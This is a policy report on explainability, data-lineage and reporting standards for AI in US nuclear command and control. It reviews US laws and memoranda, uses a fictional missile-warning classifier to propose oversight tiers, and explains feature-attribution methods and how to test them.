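# Explainability, data provenance and reporting standards for AI in strategic and nuclear forces

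## Where AI meets nuclear forces, and what the three kinds of standard are

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, radio links, procedures and people that a state's leaders use to learn of a nuclear attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold orders to use nuclear weapons. A country's strategic forces are made up of its NC3, its nuclear weapons, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them, and the systems that support all of these. American NC3 consists of more than 200 ground, air and space systems by some estimates, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

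American nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The United States calls the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety", which includes certifying the equipment and software that interact with them. Software that learned its behaviour from data is hard to certify in this way because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Three kinds of standard could make up for this by specifying what an AI system must be able to explain, what records of its data and models must exist, and what its owners must report, to whom and when.

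### Three kinds of software under one name

The common claim that AI has been part of nuclear command for decades is true of rule-based automation, in which a programmer writes the rules. In the 1950s, the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s, Hays writes, Defense Support Program satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. Such software is generally deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer who wants to know why an alarm went off can find the threshold that the signal crossed.

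A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. Its developers choose the examples and the architecture, but they do not write the rule that separates a missile from a forest fire, and may be unable to state it afterwards. Large language models are trained on text and produce text. They can summarise intelligence reports, draft options and give reasons for their output, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced it.

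The literature tends not to distinguish rule-based systems from systems that learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) refers to "rule-based AI" in missile warning and describes expert systems both as deterministic and as improving with experience. If a regulator takes the word "AI" from such accounts without specifying which kind it means, the resulting rules could cover a radar filter from the 1960s.

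The clearest public statement of what AI the United States uses in its nuclear forces comes from an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists and officials in February 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the country uses classic, rule-based AI in several parts of these forces, such as fusing data for tactical warning, and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the country is considering generative models.

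Saltini and colleagues go further and say it is highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of large language models, work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence about NC3, because research at a laboratory does not establish that AI is used in a warning centre. The same caution applies to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI service, which Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, take as a sign of institutional commitment to AI across military operations.

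### The five functions of NC3

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, lists five functions of NC3, summarized here as warning, planning, decision, force direction and force management.

Warning has been automated the longest. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, radars track the missile, and software combines the feeds and characterises the threat. A signal that passes a preset threshold generates an alert without human action, but Saltini and colleagues write that in American practice this happens only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays allows that indications from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a newer tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America. Pathfinder fuses data from more than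 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter. Fusion software that would automatically hand tracking from one American or allied radar to another is still a proposal.

In planning, officers keep a library of prepared strike options and adapt them to a crisis. The public record of AI in this work consists mostly of hopes for what it could do. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, said in November 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collected this and similar remarks. Saltini and colleagues expect tools that would continuously generate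 and re-rank strike options, partly because of the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 review. The phrase is poor evidence about software, because Hays traces adaptive planning to the 2018 review as well, and Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 review never mentions AI.

The decision function links the president with advisers and commanders by secure conference. Command centres already use decision-support software, which selects, summarises or ranks information or options for a human who decides. Cotton said in October 2024 that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". Hays writes that such tools might one day model paths of escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time. He also reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

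Force direction means sending the order to the forces. Existing software composes authenticated emergency messages after a human has decided. In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for an order, arguing that no human operator could tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised.

Force management covers the readiness and upkeep of the forces. Automated systems report readiness without anyone polling the units. The sources disagree on whether AI has already been used for maintenance. Mishra and Reiner list machine learning that predicts equipment failures among historical uses in NC3, but in 2025 Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described such prediction as something AI tools "could" do. Participants in the Federation's workshop rated maintenance among the least risky uses and planning,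 targeting and decision support among the riskiest.

Official interest has grown since these accounts appeared. In a speech reported by Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands Strategic Command, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's efforts alongside NC3 modernisation.

### The promises of human control

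Governments have responded to these concerns mainly by promising that a human will decide. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Strategic Command repeated this commitment to Congress in March 2025, under the next administration. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers the information behind a decision as well as the order itself. It does not specify which actions are critical or what the human must be able to see or do.

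President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower promise when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define control or provide a way to check it, and it did not cover the information on which a leader decides. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the statement with a provision then before Congress that is now law.

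The provision is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-159* (2024) on December 23, 2024. The full wording is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. Subsection (a) is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. It welcomes AI for securing strategic communications and early warning networks, for more efficient planning and for modelling how weapons work, and it urges "particular care" that such tools do not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Subsection (b) declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it lists the safeguards at stake:

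- the working of the weapons themselves (their "functionality"),
- "the validation of communications from command authorities", or
- the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use ("requiring positive human actions in execution").

The section requires less than its reputation suggests. It uses the verb "should", does not define AI, names no responsible office, sets no deadline, and creates no duty to explain, record or report anything. The House of Representatives had wanted an explicit policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions, but the Senate's bill had no equivalent, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The enacted text does not include the phrase.

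Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, nevertheless claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". The text supports a weaker reading, in which Congress took the principle of positive human action as given and said that AI should not erode it. Two months after the act became law, the participants in the Federation's workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3.

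### What the human in the loop receives

Curlew, a fictional system, shows what these promises leave out. It is a trained classifier in a missile-warning centre that uses short sequences of infrared satellite images to sort each hot spot into one of four categories: ballistic missile launch, space launch, fire or industrial heat, and reflected sunlight. (Sunlight has a category because in 1983 a Soviet warning system misidentified it as American missiles.) Curlew gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and if the score for a missile launch reaches 0.90, an alert appears on a watch officer's screen.

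A contractor trained Curlew on 60,000 labelled sequences. A third are real recordings, and the rest come from a simulator because real recordings of the launches that matter most are scarce. The contractor retrains the model every quarter, and version 7 is in service.

At dawn one day, Curlew gives a hot spot over a rival's missile field a score of 0.94. Radar cannot confirm or refute it for some minutes. The watch officer passes the alert to a commander, the commander joins a conference, and an adviser tells the president that satellites have detected a probable launch with high confidence. By Hays's figures, an intercontinental attack may leave only 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Humans have acted at every step and a human will decide, so every promise in the previous section holds. Yet they are all relying on a classification made by Curlew, and the president hears only the phrase "high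 confidence" as a measure of its certainty.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. For Curlew, a display might mark the frames that raised the score, show the most similar training examples, or recalculate the score with the sun at a different angle. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. If the display highlights a streak that looks like a plume when the score came from a sensor fault, it gives the officer a reason to stop doubting the score, which is worse than giving no explanation.

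Data provenance is the record of where data came from and who has held it. For one of Curlew's recordings, it would list the satellite, the date, the archive that stored the file and the firm that labelled it. Data lineage is the record of every step that turned source data into training data, a model and an output. It would show that someone resampled the images in March, that a script discarded sequences shorter than eight seconds, and that version 7 came from the remaining files. Data with good provenance can still have bad lineage, because the script may have discarded most of the examples of sunlight even if every recording is genuine. An AI bill of materials condenses much of this into a machine-readable list of a system's data, models, software and suppliers.

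Reporting is a duty to give specified information to a named recipient by a set time. The air force might have to notify a certifying office before it loads version 8, tell a higher command within hours of a false alert, and send a legislative committee a yearly count of systems like Curlew. Reporting informs people who may not have known to ask for the records.

Under the two-sensor rule, Curlew's error goes no further if the radar detects nothing, whether or not anyone knows why the error occurred. This safeguard depends on the two channels failing independently. Suppose each gives a false alarm on 1 ambiguous event in 1,000. If the channels are independent, both will be wrong on 1 event in 1,000,000. Now suppose the same contractor supplies classifiers for both, trained with a simulator that contains one flaw, so that whenever the satellite channel is wrong, the radar channel is also wrong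 one time in ten. The joint rate is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. The operators would see two sensors in agreement, and only the lineage records of the two classifiers would reveal the common simulator.

People are also poor at catching such errors unaided. The Federation's workshop discussed a considerable literature on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. General Neuman had a similar worry but concluded that there must be a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and, if the data is corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. But the human cannot tell either without a record to check the data against, so his premise is an argument for recording provenance.

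None of this proves that AI belongs in a warning centre. The Federation recommends first asking whether a change of doctrine or a simpler upgrade would give the same decision time at less risk. According to Hays, most analysts would confine AI to supporting roles. But the difficulty arises even with Curlew, which has a supporting role.

### Who asks for what

The standards serve people who want different things from the same system, so an answer that satisfies one may be useless to another.

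| Who asks | What they need to know about Curlew | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why does this hot spot score 0.94, and what would lower the score? | A faithful explanation, readable in seconds |
| Commander | When has version 7 been wrong before, and does this case look similar? | An explanation together with the record of past errors |
| Certifier | Is the version in service the one that passed its tests, and what data went into it? | Lineage and a bill of materials |
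| Legislature | How many such systems exist, how often do they fail, and who approved them? | Regular reports and incident reports, some of them classified |
| Rival state | Could Curlew mistake our space launch for an attack, and can it trigger anything by itself? | A limited disclosure that gives away no weakness |

An answer to a rival would be a confidence-building measure, a step short of arms limits that states take to reduce misunderstanding between them. This answer is also the hardest to give, because a rival with a full account of what fools Curlew would know how to fool it.

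In public, these standards for nuclear systems exist mostly as proposals. Hays wants commanders and civilian leaders to understand why an AI system produces a given assessment, and he wants independent audits with red teams, groups that attack a system to find its faults. He names proprietary software and excessive compartmentalisation of secrets as the main obstacles. To make AI systems less opaque, he proposes "transparent logic paths" and easy-to-follow steps, which suit rule-based software much better than a neural network like Curlew's.

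### How little is public

Binding rules may already exist, but the Pentagon classifies its directives and instructions on certifying NC3 systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require explanations or data records for machine-learning software. Saltini and colleagues say that they inferred the main function of several subsystems and "connected the dots" on AI from open literature. Much of the public information about AI in American NC3 consists of officers' speeches, contractors' brochures, and careful guesses based on both.

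Other countries disclose less than the United States. Public descriptions of their NC3 deal mostly with who commands and how old the equipment is. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network with Cold War roots under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with little old hardware to retrofit, so it could adopt new technology faster, though this does not show that it has. India divides authority between a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority, also led by the prime minister, relies on a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division. Saltini and colleagues, who give these outlines, do not identify any AI system in service in these four countries.

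There is slightly more information about intentions. The Federation of American Scientists reported that by February 2025 four of the five major nuclear powers, all except Russia, had made political statements in favour of human control, but with no agreed understanding of what that means in practice. The workshop's participants feared that states would fill such gaps with worst-case assumptions, for example that a rival has already connected its launch systems to its early-warning systems.

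## Deciding which systems the requirements cover

A duty to explain, record or report binds nobody until someone decides which systems it applies to. The simplest boundary is the official inventory of NC3 systems, but countries define NC3 differently. In China the term mainly means command and control software, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for all five functions, from warning to force management. This comparison comes from *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A bigger problem is that much of what shapes a nuclear decision comes from systems that aren't on any NC3 inventory.

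### The case for looking upstream

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who led some of the Pentagon's first AI programmes, argues for a much wider boundary in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He writes that the air force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of ordinary sensors, networks and platforms feed into them or could. AI in these adjacent systems will influence nuclear decisions even if a state keeps AI out of NC3 entirely, and the people making those decisions may not know it.

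Suppose an analyst at a regional headquarters asks a general-purpose chat tool to summarize forty reports on a rival's missile brigade. The reports describe launchers leaving their base for an annual exercise, but the summary omits the exercise. A conventional command network carries the summary to other headquarters, where intelligence fusion software combines it with satellite imagery and produces an assessment that the rival is dispersing its missiles. The next morning Curlew, the fictional warning classifier, reports a probable launch from the same area. An adviser who has read the assessment now believes that two sources agree. The chat tool, the network and the fusion software have all affected a nuclear decision, but a rule that covers only NC3 might not apply to any of them.

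Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. He also wants studies that map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous. The routes are harder to map for AI agents, programs that act across several networks with little supervision, because their routes are not fixed in advance.

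He argues from reasoning and professional experience, and cites no nuclear assessment that AI has distorted. He also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, which is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's 2024 remark that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled decision support. But the upstream argument depends only on staff using AI somewhere in the chain without telling the next reader, which is easy to believe of any large headquarters.

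### What it costs to cover too much

Requirements that cover many systems can weaken scrutiny of the most important ones. Suppose 600 AI tools feed into a nuclear command's decisions, directly or indirectly, and its reviewers have 6,000 hours a year between them. They could spend ten hours on each tool, which is enough to notice missing paperwork but little else. If they reviewed only the dozen tools most able to corrupt a nuclear decision, they would have 500 hours for each.

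Broad coverage has other drawbacks. Staff who must file a nuclear-grade dossier for a chat tool may use an unregistered one instead. Publicly labeling conventional sensors "nuclear-relevant" would reveal to a rival which ones to attack. The extra requirements can also delay AI where it helps. Shanahan himself expects clear value at minimal risk in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific discovery.

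A regulator can limit these burdens by working backwards from the decision. It would list the outputs that a president, commander or crew would act on, such as an alert, an assessment, a set of options or an order, and then trace the inputs to each. It could stop tracing a branch where a check using different data and different software would expose a mistake before anyone acted. The regulator would register every AI tool it found, recording the tool's owner, its model and where its output goes, but impose heavier duties only for tools without such a check. This approach is an inference from Shanahan's argument, and none of the laws and policies described below requires it.

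The register also needs a definition of AI that leaves out the radar filters of the 1960s. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, offer one that depends on how a system behaves. They would give a military system enhanced oversight if it meets both of these criteria:

- It needs machine learning to function, and the learning brings specific risks, such as drifting after deployment or failing in conditions unlike its training data.
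- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human supervises.

The word "advice" matters because many definitions of autonomous weapons cover only systems that select and attack targets themselves. The test excludes a rule-based radar filter and covers a language model that recommends targets. It probably covers Curlew too, although its makers could argue that it describes a hot spot without advising anyone. The test fits nuclear forces badly in one respect, because it would exclude software that chooses the route for a launch order. That software gives no advice on force, but a lost order would break the always/never rule.

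### Section 1533 and the 500-user threshold

The main American law in force that sorts military AI by risk is section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. It covers the whole Pentagon and does not mention nuclear systems. Congress ordered a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with assessment levels "based on ultimate use case-based risk" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The same model could therefore face a more demanding assessment in a command post than in a payroll office. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers built the model.

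The team had to exist by June 1, 2026, and must finish the framework by June 1, 2027. The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028 to assess every "major" AI system it uses. A system is major only if it meets three conditions together:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions.

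Systems still in research or testing are not covered. Nearly everything the Pentagon does meets the last condition, so whether a system is covered depends largely on the 500-user condition.

If five crews of twelve watch officers use Curlew, it has 60 users, too few to make it a major system, even though its alerts could reach the president. A chat tool that 3,000 headquarters staff use to edit their writing would easily pass the threshold. Section 1533 does not define "user", so the Pentagon could count everyone who receives an alert, but it is not required to.

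Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) raise this objection more generally in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. They say that only a few people might have access to some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, and that it is unclear how far the framework will govern those systems. They also note that Congress left "use case-based risk" undefined and allowed 18 months for a framework, though developers release new models many times a year. They propose that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess systems below the threshold and, if necessary, require standards for them.

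The threshold makes some sense because it gives a very large department an easy way to choose what to assess first. The Pentagon remains free to assess smaller systems, and its classified directives on certifying NC3 may already require it to. The team's membership is a separate weakness. The law gives seats to the combatant commands, including Strategic Command, but does not name any office responsible for nuclear surety as a member. The Secretary of Defense could add one.

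Other sections of the same act cover intelligence agencies, which supply much upstream material. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common AI uses, and the standards must cover nine qualities, including efficacy, transparency and trustworthiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls these standards risk-based and adds that section 6602 requires each agency to track similar qualities in the AI it buys or builds. These provisions come closer to Shanahan's concern than section 1533 does, but a model that a few analysts built to follow one rival's missile brigades may not count as a "common" use under section 6603.

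### The 2024 framework and what replaced it

For about nineteen months the executive branch had its own categories. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House released with it the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* lists three categories that the framework regulated: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel. Newsday reported that the prohibitions covered any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

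High-impact uses were lawful, but agencies had to follow minimum practices for assessing risk, monitor the systems and train their users, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that agencies also had to document and retain their AI models and use standard methods to check data quality after deployment. These duties are closer to data provenance and lineage than anything in section 1533. A ban on automated nuclear use would not have applied to Curlew, which triggers nothing by itself, so any obligations on such a system would have had to come from the high-impact category.

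President Trump revoked the arrangement on June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the 2024 framework, but Biden's memorandum had called for that framework, so the rescission probably covers it too. The framework's ban on automated nuclear use is therefore probably no longer American policy, unless a later document restores it. A president cannot rescind Section 1638 of the previous year's defence act, with its policy on positive human action, by memorandum, because it is a statute.

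The new memorandum gives officials 90 days, or until September 3, 2026, to issue a classified annex and a policy, with reporting requirements, for AI in national security systems. No public version of the policy was apparent by early October. The memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons or set tiers. It requires all AI in the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The list omits explainability, so Curlew could perform well in tests, have an off switch and meet all four requirements even if no one could find out why it gave a hot spot a score of 0.94.

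In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda, since both make human commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. His co-author Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, stresses that the government now brings testing in-house and writes assurance into its contracts. The memoranda support Horowitz on accountability. But the change is large for anyone who needs to know which systems carry extra duties, because a public set of categories has disappeared and its successor may be partly secret.

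### Proposals for stricter tiers

Three days before Trump's memorandum, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), that would write categories into law. Its definition of a "high-consequence" application mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but covers only uses that the Secretary of Defense designates. The list of uses the Secretary must designate is narrower, and its nuclear entry is AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation. Curlew does neither, so it would be covered only if the Secretary chose to designate it under a general clause about risks such as "strategic surprise".

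The bill would require substantial evidence before deployment for the systems it does cover. A senior official would have to confirm realistic testing, a written account of limitations and failure modes, fallback procedures, and logs good enough for an investigation. The bill would not require explanations of individual outputs.

Su and colleagues propose that regulators set higher standards for AI that may become part of nuclear and nuclear-related systems, even in classified settings. Their model is the structure of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI almost unregulated. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has no obligations under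 it for software that serves only its nuclear forces. SIPRI's proposal would therefore need new national law or military regulation.

The SIPRI report also calls for AI-specific safety and security standards across the life cycle of nuclear weapons, comparable to existing practice on cyber risk, and suggests a shutdown mechanism as a fail-safe. The idea comes from a commitment that technology companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety. Switching off a warning classifier in a crisis would leave its operators with less warning, so they would need a backup. NSPM-11 also bars any company from holding the power to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, so the government would have to control the switch.

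The most detailed proposal for American nuclear forces is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from June 2025. It distinguishes modelling how warheads age, which is mostly internal to the Department of Energy, from early warning and decision support, where judgements are urgent and mistakes could lead to escalation. A poorly secured ageing model could still leak weapons data.

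The memo would have Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads), the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices write a common framework. Strategic Command and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would then apply it, using three kinds of test:

- how often a model makes things up when it works on data like the data it will meet in service,
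- whether operators rely on it too much when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and
- how the system and its operators hold up when a red team attacks them.

The second test is the most valuable of these, because it examines the human and the software together. The first suits a language model better than a classifier like Curlew, which misclassifies things but does not invent text. The memo calls for stricter oversight where failure could affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence, but it sets no thresholds, so two officials acting in good faith could assign the same system different levels of oversight. Under the memo, Strategic Command also helps judge tools that it wants to use.

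### Sorting four systems

The tiers below illustrate how a regulator could set such thresholds. The examples are Curlew and three fictional systems with invented numbers of users. One predicts which missile parts will fail. Another is a language model that condenses intelligence reports into one page for a commander. The last chooses the route for sending an authenticated order to the forces, a use General Neuman proposed in 2025.

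The first criterion is the consequence of a system's worst plausible error. If that error could distort a nuclear decision or stop an order, the system goes into the critical tier. It moves down to the significant tier only if independent evidence or an independent backup would expose or compensate for the error before anyone acted on it. Systems with milder consequences are routine, unless one error could affect a whole force at once.

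| System and users | Worst plausible error | Time to correct it | Independent evidence or backup | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance prediction (2,000) | A worn part stays in a missile | Weeks | Mechanics' inspections | Routine |
| Curlew (60) | Leaders prepare to answer an attack that is not happening | Minutes, but leaders start to act sooner | Radar, if its software shares nothing with Curlew's | Critical |
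| Briefing tool (3,000) | A commander weighs options on a false picture | Hours in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | The original reports, if anyone reads them | Significant for daily briefings, critical for nuclear options |
| Message routing (40) | An order arrives late or never | Seconds or minutes | A second copy on a fixed path | Critical without the copy, significant with it |

On these numbers, only the maintenance model and the briefing tool have enough users to be major systems under section 1533. The threshold would leave out the classifier and the router, where there is the least time to correct an error.

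Tiers are assigned by use, so the same software can move between them. If the air force cancelled routine inspections because the maintenance model seemed good enough, it would lose the inspection results that had kept the model's errors harmless. A bad prediction could then leave the same worn part in every missile, and the model would belong in the significant tier. The briefing tool is harder to place, because people who trust it for routine briefings will want to use it in a crisis. Its owner could either meet the critical standard from the start or block the tool from work on nuclear options.

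Curlew stays critical even with an entirely separate radar, because leaders would join a conference, and might put forces on alert, before the radar could produce a result. A rival could see those forces move. The router can move to a less critical category because a copy of the order travels over a fixed path at the same time. For the router, this cheap design change achieves more than an explanation would.

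Each tier would add to the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | What the system must be able to explain | Records | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | What the model bases its predictions on and where it does badly | A bill of materials and a log of versions | An entry in the register |
| Significant | The data or documents behind each output | Lineage of the training data, and a log of outputs that staff used | Notice to the certifying office before any new use |
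| Critical | Why it produced each output, in a form that reviewers have tested for faithfulness and operators have tried under time pressure | A list of everything the system shares with the channels meant to check it | A request for approval before each new version, and prompt reports of incidents |

The owner of a critical system would combine this material in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is fit for a stated use. For the router, the case would focus on delivery under jamming and on proof that the second path works, because an explanation of why the router chose one radio link over another would not help anyone in the seconds available.

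Most disputes would be about independence, because claiming independent evidence is the easiest way out of the critical tier, and the people who make the claim want the system in service. A system should therefore be placed in the higher tier by default, unless its owner can prove independence to an office outside the programme, which makes the decision. If the router's owner says that a second path protects the order, that office should ask for the path's software, list of suppliers and maintenance records, and watch a test in which the router fails.

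## Choosing explanations that can be checked

The critical tier sketched above requires explanations that reviewers have tested for faithfulness. Reviewers can only test an explanation if it includes a falsifiable claim about how the software works. For example, they can test "The score depended mainly on frames 12 to 15" by replacing those frames and checking whether the score falls. They cannot test "The system detected a launch signature" for faithfulness because it includes no such claim.

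No public American rule in force specifies what kind of explanation a nuclear system must give, and most of the available tests come from civilian research. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, is the closest thing to official thinking. It treats explainability as one way to control some risks, since a user who understands an output may avoid acting on a bad one. On that view, the owner of an explanation should know how often it fails, as with any other safeguard.

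### Models simple enough to read

The most direct option is a model that a person can read. The model itself is the explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model works. A readable version of Curlew might report a launch if a hot spot brightens for at least 40 seconds, moves against the background and lies more than 10 degrees from the sun's reflection. Short decision trees and scorecards that add up points work the same way.

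A reviewer can still check that the system in service follows its written rules. She gives an engineer the rules and 1,000 logged inputs, and the engineer uses new software to compute the outputs. Any mismatch with the outputs in the system's log means that somebody changed the system or described it wrongly.

Readability has limits. If a neural network decides whether the hot spot "moves against the background", the rule still depends on an opaque step. People can inspect a tree with 4,000 branches, but nobody could keep it all in mind. A clear rule can also be wrong, for instance if 10 degrees is too small a margin for sunlight on high cloud.

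### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution keeps the opaque model and scores how much each input contributed to the output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, which colours the pixels that mattered most. When there are only a few inputs, the method with the strongest theoretical basis is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

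Suppose that fusion software downstream of Curlew calculates a threat score from infrared (I), radar (R) and an intelligence report (N). An engineer runs it on every combination of inputs. With no inputs the score is 0. Infrared alone gives 0.4, radar alone 0.2 and the report alone 0. Infrared and radar together give 0.9, infrared and the report 0.5, radar and the report 0.3, and all three 1.0. The Shapley value of an input i is

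φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of the other inputs (including the empty set), |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the software's score when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when it joins S. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two inputs that could precede it when it comes second.

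| Input | Added when first (weight 1/3) | Added when second (weight 1/6 each) | Added when last (weight 1/3) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 0.4 | 0.7 after radar, 0.5 after the report | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| Radar | 0.2 | 0.5 after infrared, 0.3 after the report | 0.5 | 0.367 |
| Report | 0 | 0.1 after infrared, 0.1 after radar | 0.1 | 0.067 |

For infrared, the sum is 0.4/3 + 0.7/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.7/3 = 0.567. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the full score of 1.0.

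The calculation uses only the software's own scores, so it cannot show that a score is right. If the hot spot was sunlight, and the radar software had the same flaw that caused Curlew's error, the values would still be 0.567, 0.367 and 0.067, the same as for a correct warning.

Shapley values also leave out much of how the software behaves. A second program that adds 0.567 for infrared, 0.367 for radar and 0.067 for the report would have the same Shapley values, but without radar it would score about 0.63, while the first program scores 0.5. An officer who wants to know what happens if the radar is wrong can't find out from the values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves more generally that Shapley-based methods and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about how a model behaves.

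The engineer also has to decide what "no radar" means. She could feed in zeros, an average reading or readings from another day, and each choice can give different values. The number of combinations doubles with every input, so 30 inputs have more than a billion. For models with more inputs, the software can only estimate the values from a sample of the combinations.

The basic test of an attribution is to alter the input it ranks first and see whether the output changes more than when the other inputs are altered. In the example, removing infrared lowers the score by 0.7, removing radar by 0.5 and removing the report by 0.1, which matches the attribution's ranking. For Curlew, the reviewer should swap in plausible frames from other recordings rather than blank ones, because blank frames are unlike anything in the training data and the score might change for that reason alone.

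Another test erases what the model has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should then change drastically. But maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges of objects in the picture.

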